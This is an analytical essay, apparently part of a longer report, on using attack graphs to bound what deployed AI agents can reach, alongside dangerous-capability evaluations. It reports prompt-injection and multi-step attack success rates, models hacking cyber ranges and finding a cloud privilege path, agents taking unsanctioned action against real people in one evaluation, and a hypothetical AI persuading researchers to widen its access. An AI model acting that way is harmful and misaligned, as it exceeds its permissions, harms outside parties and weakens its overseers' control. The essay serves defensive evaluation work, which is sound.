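Tests can also stop too soon. The judges found evidence of harm in the agent's response to the first message in only 1.1% of X-AgentRed's scenarios, but 19.2% eventually ended in harm. When X-AgentRed repaired paths that had failed, 15.5% of the new attempts were harmful. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to weigh harms and benefits before each call, STAC's success rate after one message fell from 87.4% to 58.6%. After three messages, it rose to 86.7%, close to the 93.4% without the instruction.

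A result may not carry over to another deployment, even one with the same model. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran 128 cases with planted instructions in three agent programs. GLM-5.2 did what the attacker wanted in 54.7% of runs in OpenClaw but only 12.6% in Nanobot. Of the four models they compared, GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw. A team that tested its agent in Nanobot and then moved it to OpenClaw would have to test it again.

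Before deleting a path from the graph, an analyst needs to know why the test failed. If the model refused or took a different route, the deployment still allows the path. If the test environment lacked an account that the real one has, the test didn't reach the step being checked. The analyst can keep the model's choices from affecting the test by calling the tool directly, as SCAN-MCP's analysts did. If the server rejects that call because the account has no permission, rewording the request won't help, and the analyst can remove that step for that account until its permissions change.

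## What the graph can add to dangerous-capability evaluations

Calling a tool directly can show that a server allows a step, but a model also needs skill to carry out some steps. AI companies and government institutes measure models' skill at harmful tasks with dangerous-capability evaluations, usually in environments built for the purpose. An attack graph describes one deployment and needs facts about the model from another source, so each method could supply information the other lacks.

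### What the evaluations measure

In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing whether a model is able to cause extreme harm, which they called dangerous-capability evaluation, and separately whether it is inclined to. Phuong and colleagues published an early set of dangerous-capability evaluations in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), covering persuasion, hacking, self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself) and a model's reasoning about itself. They found early warning signs in Google's Gemini 1.0 models but no strong dangerous capabilities.

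Hacking tests now give very different results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, includes a High and a Critical threshold for hacking ability. According to OpenAI, a model is Critical if it can do either of these things:

- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help
- devise a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal

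OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. When it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it rated that model Critical.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one with a 32-step attack on a company network and the other with a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied the amount of computing a model could use by the same factor, its performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of leveling off. A model's measured ability therefore depends partly on how much computing the tester allows.

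Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the company network in April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges, and in December it announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had beaten the hardest. Zero Energy has stronger security than the earlier network, and its builders did not plant a way in. These are the results that Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported:

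| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but an attacker who can try again for $168 has little need for a higher rate.

Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, also found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges on real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium ones and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the difficulty labels are an unreliable guide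 to what a model can do.

AISI tested both Astra models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so its results show what the models can do, not how the public versions behave. A software team also can't determine from these results what its own agent could reach, because that depends on the agent's tools and permissions as well as its model.

### Present means and obtainable means

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, gave this gap a vocabulary. They use "affordances" for the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as internet access, and define three sets of capabilities:

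| Capabilities | What the system could do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | Anything it could do with any affordances whatever | A chatbot saved in storage can hold a conversation |
| Contextual | What it could do now, with its present affordances | The stored chatbot can do nothing until someone loads it |
| Reachable | What it could do with its present affordances and any it could obtain from here | A chatbot that is bad at arithmetic can add large numbers if it can browse to a calculator |

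Contextual capabilities are a subset of reachable ones, which are a subset of absolute ones. Giving a system more affordances enlarges the first two sets but does not change its absolute capabilities.

The difference between contextual and reachable capabilities resembles the difference between the first and last rounds of a closure calculation. The build-log agent can read logs and post comments from the start, but it can publish the key only after obtaining it. Sharkey and colleagues defined reachable capabilities but gave no procedure for listing them. An attack graph provides one, at least for the steps an analyst has written down.

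In their account, reachable capabilities also depend on the system's skill. Their example is a dangerous system whose only link to the outside world is a terminal that researchers use to talk to it. If it is capable enough, it might persuade the researchers to give it internet access, and its reachable capabilities would then be large even though its contextual ones are small. To include this in an attack graph, the analyst would have to add a step for persuading a researcher and decide whether this particular model could do it.

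Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes to expand a system's affordances, for example by adding a tool, removing a guardrail or releasing the system to more people. A company that followed this advice would reassess an agent that received a new password, even if its model stayed the same. By contrast, the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose AI models, not AI systems. It asks providers to consider a model's affordances as well as its capabilities and propensities, but a provider cannot know every account that its customers will connect to the model.

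### DeepMind's bottlenecks

Evaluators have begun to describe attacks as sequences. The Frontier Model Forum's industry report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that companies set out the steps an attacker must take and the assumptions behind them. Google DeepMind had already developed a method for using such sequences to decide what to test and where to put defenses.

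The method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) starts with a "basket" of attack chains that represent current and expected ways of attacking. The researchers then looked for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers and give defenders the best chance to interrupt the attack. To help find these, they asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in historical attacks, and they studied where attackers had already used AI. Finally, they considered how the abilities a model shows in tests could reduce the cost of the expensive stages.

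The time a model saves an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it speeds up. Suppose that a skilled attacker needs one day to find a target, two days to get in, and 20 days to move through the network unnoticed. A model that halves the first stage cuts the total from 23 days to 22.5, or by 2%, while one that halves the last stage cuts it to 13 days, or by 43%. Two models with the same average score on hacking tasks could therefore differ greatly in how much they help an attacker.

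Google DeepMind's (2025) summary says the framework covers every phase of an attack and helps experts decide which defenses to build first. This is the closest any laboratory's dangerous-capability evaluation has come to using an attack graph. However, its attack chains come from the history of attacks in general, so they don't show which routes exist in a given company. The framework also compares costs, whereas a closure only records whether an outcome is possible. If attackers could already complete a stage, the closure would look the same after AI made that stage ten times cheaper.

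The cost comparison is useful for an outside attacker, who has a limited budget and many possible targets. It matters less for an agent that already holds the permissions it would misuse. The build-log agent, for example, can post a key with one tool call.

### Choosing which chains to test

A deployment can have far more tool chains than anyone could test, but only some of them end in a forbidden outcome. An attack graph identifies those chains and can mark which of their steps require skill.

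An attack graph helps an evaluator avoid testing the wrong thing. Suppose an agent could get to payroll records either by exploiting a flaw in a server or by using a password it finds in a shared document. The graph would show that the password route is open, and that route takes almost no skill. If the evaluator tests only hacking and the model fails, the company may wrongly conclude that its payroll is safe from the agent. The hacking test result matters only once the company has removed the password.

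A graph can also make testing more efficient. If a model succeeds at each of five difficult steps half the time, independently, it completes the whole chain in one attempt out of 32 on average. An evaluator who ran the whole chain 20 times would have a 53% chance of never seeing it work. Testing each step separately 20 times would almost certainly show that the model can do all five. Similarly, Phuong and colleagues divided hard tasks into milestones because a model that fails the whole task may still get most of the way.

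To test a later step separately, the evaluator has to start the agent partway along the chain. Li, He and colleagues did something similar in STAC, where the agent appeared to have made every call except the last. Such a test can't show that the model would find the chain itself or follow it through all five steps, so the evaluator still needs a few runs of the whole chain.

X-AgentRed already uses a graph to choose its tests, but Jung and colleagues designed it to find ordinary requests that lead to bad outcomes in simulated services. It does not assess whether a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, and it does not test a customer's actual deployment.

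### Giving the test the deployment's tools

An evaluation can also go wrong by giving the model different tools from those it will have when deployed. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that an agent's performance depends on its interfaces, memory, permissions and ability to recover from mistakes, as well as on its base model. They compare agents that click on a screen with agents that run commands. A click has to land in the right place at the right moment, so a small error can stop a task. A command combines many small steps and often gives more direct control over files and networks. A model that struggles when tested with a mouse might therefore do much better once it is deployed with a shell.

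The inventory behind an attack graph records what the test should include. Hsu and colleagues follow the same logic in their proposed profiles for banks' agents. They describe the scope of a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is how independently the agent works, O the conditions it works in, A⁺ the kinds of action it may take, A⁻ the kinds it must not take, and C the controls around it. The scope then determines the test environment, what counts as failure, and how the bank may word its claim about the agent.

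Some of these tests don't require the agent to do anything. If an agent's credentials permit a kind of action outside A⁺, the bank's claim is false, even if the agent has never taken one. Hsu and colleagues treat an excessive permission as a failure in itself. A closure applies the same standard to outcomes that need several permissions together. A closure would be most useful for agents that carry out whole tasks, since at the lower levels of independence in Hsu and colleagues' scheme, the agent either takes no action or waits for a person to start each one.

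Differences between a test and a deployment can distort the result in either direction. In July 2026, AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts, which would make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-defended company. A test that leaves out one of the deployment's passwords could make the agent look safer than it is. The inventory lets an evaluator list these differences and judge which ones matter.

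The test environment is also a deployment, and the access it gives agents can be dangerous. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation with open internet access in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

### Supplying a worst case

Sharkey and colleagues warn against overstating what tests of a system's behavior guarantee, because a failed test doesn't rule a capability out. Even an evaluator who runs a great many tests ends up with a lower bound on what the agent can reach. A closure gives an upper bound, if the lists of conditions and steps are complete:

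outcomes reached in tests ⊆ outcomes the agent can reach ⊆ closure

The first relation also requires that the tests match the deployment. When a forbidden outcome is outside the closure, the team has a reason to approve the deployment that doesn't depend on the model's good behavior. When the outcome is in the closure but no test has reached it, the team still doesn't know whether the agent can reach it in practice, and can either remove a permission or run more tests. If a test reaches an outcome outside the closure, something is missing from the graph.

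Tests of propensity are a weaker basis for approval. Sharkey and colleagues expect propensity to be harder to test than capability, because one demonstration shows that a system can do something dangerous, but measuring how inclined it is to do so takes a representative sample of the settings it might encounter. A team that approved a deployment because its model rarely misused credentials would also have to repeat the measurement for the next model, while a team that removed the credentials would not, unless the new model could find another way to get them.

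No laboratory or institute appears to have published a dangerous-capability evaluation that uses an attack graph of a deployment in any of these three ways. The closest organizational link is SpecterOps, the company behind the attack-path software BloodHound. It built Zero Energy with AISI, and its page *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking it for help with the earlier ranges. Another of its pages, *Secure your AI Enterprise*, advertises test environments with "known completion paths". Whoever builds such an environment must know at least one path through it, which is much less than a graph of everything an agent could reach. Some companies may also use the technique internally without having written about it.

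### When the model finds new steps

An analyst who draws an attack graph has to know which steps are possible, and for a skilled model, perhaps nobody does. MulVAL could take most of the security flaws in its graphs from public databases because it modeled attackers who used known flaws. A model that finds new flaws can take steps that are in no database. Upgrading the model can therefore make the graph wrong, even if the company changes nothing else about the deployment. The graph would then understate what the agent can reach, since a missing step can hide every outcome that depends on it.

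Zero Energy is strong evidence for this objection. AISI says the models found paths it had not intentionally placed there, so a graph of the planned routes would have been empty. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

AISI also had models attack a staging copy of its own research platform, which had the same defenses as the live version but no real data. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that the models, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, found a five-step path to other users' work and data. The path required no action by those users and depended on a mistake in how the platform separated users. One model found it for less than £150. AISI's engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but they thought a routine review would probably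 have missed it. An attack graph they had drawn beforehand from their own knowledge would very likely have left it out.

An attack graph could go out of date within months, because the tasks that models can complete are quickly getting longer. The nonprofit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth in a year. Horizons were about one hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Suppose an analyst leaves a step out of the graph because it would take a specialist 100 hours and the model's horizon is 27. If the trend continued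 and applied to that kind of work, within about seven months a model would have an even chance of completing the step.

The date is less sensitive to measurement errors than the horizon is. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But with a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date by only about four months.

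Most of METR's tasks are not attacks, so the calculation is a rough guide. However, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported in May 2026 that AISI's estimates for hacking tasks were consistent with METR's figures for software tasks. The 50% success threshold understates the danger when an attacker or an agent can try repeatedly.

Performance also rises with the computing budget, so the graph can go out of date even without a new model. An agent that can't complete a step with $50 may be able to with $500. An analyst would have to decide which budget to assume, much as Phillips and Swiler had to decide how much skill and money to give their attacker.

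### Ways to keep a graph useful

One reply is to leave the model's skill out of the graph and assume the worst. MulVAL could already test what would happen if one or two programs had undiscovered flaws. For 50 programs, that means running the analysis 1,275 times, once for each program and once for each of the 1,225 pairs. An analyst who finds that too optimistic can assume that the agent will take over every machine it can contact. The graph then depends on connections and permissions, which the company controls, and a more skillful model doesn't add any steps.

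Two models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so this assumption, which would have sounded extreme a few years ago, now looks fairly realistic for an agent that can contact a similar network. It has the drawback Miller found in his topology-based bound. If an agent has wide access to a company's network, almost everything will be in the closure, and the graph will be of little use for deciding between two such deployments. It can still show the benefit of cutting a connection or giving the agent a separate machine.

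Even a worst-case graph can miss a route that nobody thought of as a connection. One example is the researchers at the terminal described by Sharkey and colleagues. Another is the series of page visits that revealed a Claude user's name and employer, although the tool's designers had tried to prevent such leaks. Assuming the agent is more skilled at the listed steps would not add these missing channels to the graph.

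A second reply is to rebuild the graph often. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* describes a system that generates MulVAL graphs and gives them to an attacking agent. The system labels each step in a path as a starting fact or the result of a rule, so a reviewer can see why the step counts as possible. The researchers evaluated how the system builds graphs, but not how well the agent attacked with them. The system also focuses on paths relevant to chosen goals, so frequent rebuilding would keep those paths current but would not give a full list of what is reachable.

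*AEGIS* (2026) presents a system that designs training exercises for defenders without a prepared graph. A language model with access to the internals of a network searches for ways to attack it, and the system tests each one separately before adding it to a path. In an exercise with 46 machines, participants rated the resulting scenarios about as highly as human-written ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. The system cut the design work from months to days.

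If a model can discover paths by itself, an attack graph is probably unnecessary for designing an exercise, because one good path is enough. But a team deciding whether to approve an agent needs to know that no path exists, and a search that finds nothing can't establish this. AEGIS's ratings come from people's experience of the exercise, so they don't measure how many paths the search missed.

The two approaches can be combined by adding the model's discoveries to the graph as new steps. AISI's cloud exercise suggests this would be affordable, since the whole two-week project used less than £1,000 of model time. In that exercise, the models produced the most serious-looking reports when they only read source code, but experienced engineers found many of these exaggerated, impossible to exploit or already dealt with elsewhere. Sorting them took more human time than either of the other methods.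 Letting an agent attack the staging system took more setup but gave more conclusive findings, including the five-step path.

This keeps a graph current only if defenders use a model about as good as the one they are worried about and spend enough on the search. AISI expects that larger budgets would have uncovered more. An organization that ran last year's model on a small budget could get a graph that looks recent but is missing the most important steps.

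The objection is much weaker for the many steps that need no special skill. Any model that can run an agent can forward a customer's details, paste a log into a comment or approve a payment, so a more capable model doesn't change whether these steps are possible. A graph of such steps goes out of date when someone changes the tools, accounts or data. A company can monitor those changes, although many public MCP servers change without notice.

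A mixed graph can record why each step is included or left out. If the analyst left out a step because the agent lacks a permission, the entry holds until the permissions change. If the analyst left it out because the model wasn't good enough, the entry should expire when a new model arrives or the budget increases, and a dangerous-capability evaluation is the natural way to recheck it.

### Outside audits

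Outside auditors could also use attack graphs. Independent auditors in more established industries use a lot of non-public information, but even the best outside assessments of AI do not yet use as much.

Whether a graph would help depends on what the auditors examine. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish evaluations of the AI system from audits of its security, its deployment, the design of its training, and the governance of the company. A graph would be most relevant to a deployment audit, which considers who can use the system and what the system can access. But many deployments belong to customers, and an AI company's auditors may never see them.

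Bank customers have long experience of outside supervision, but Hsu and colleagues point out that April 2026 guidance from American banking agencies left generative and agentic AI outside the rules for managing model risk. Their proposal reserves its highest grade for deployments that a qualified independent assessor has tested. To compute a closure, the assessor would need access to the agent's tools, credentials and connections, because a report on the model's capabilities would not describe them.
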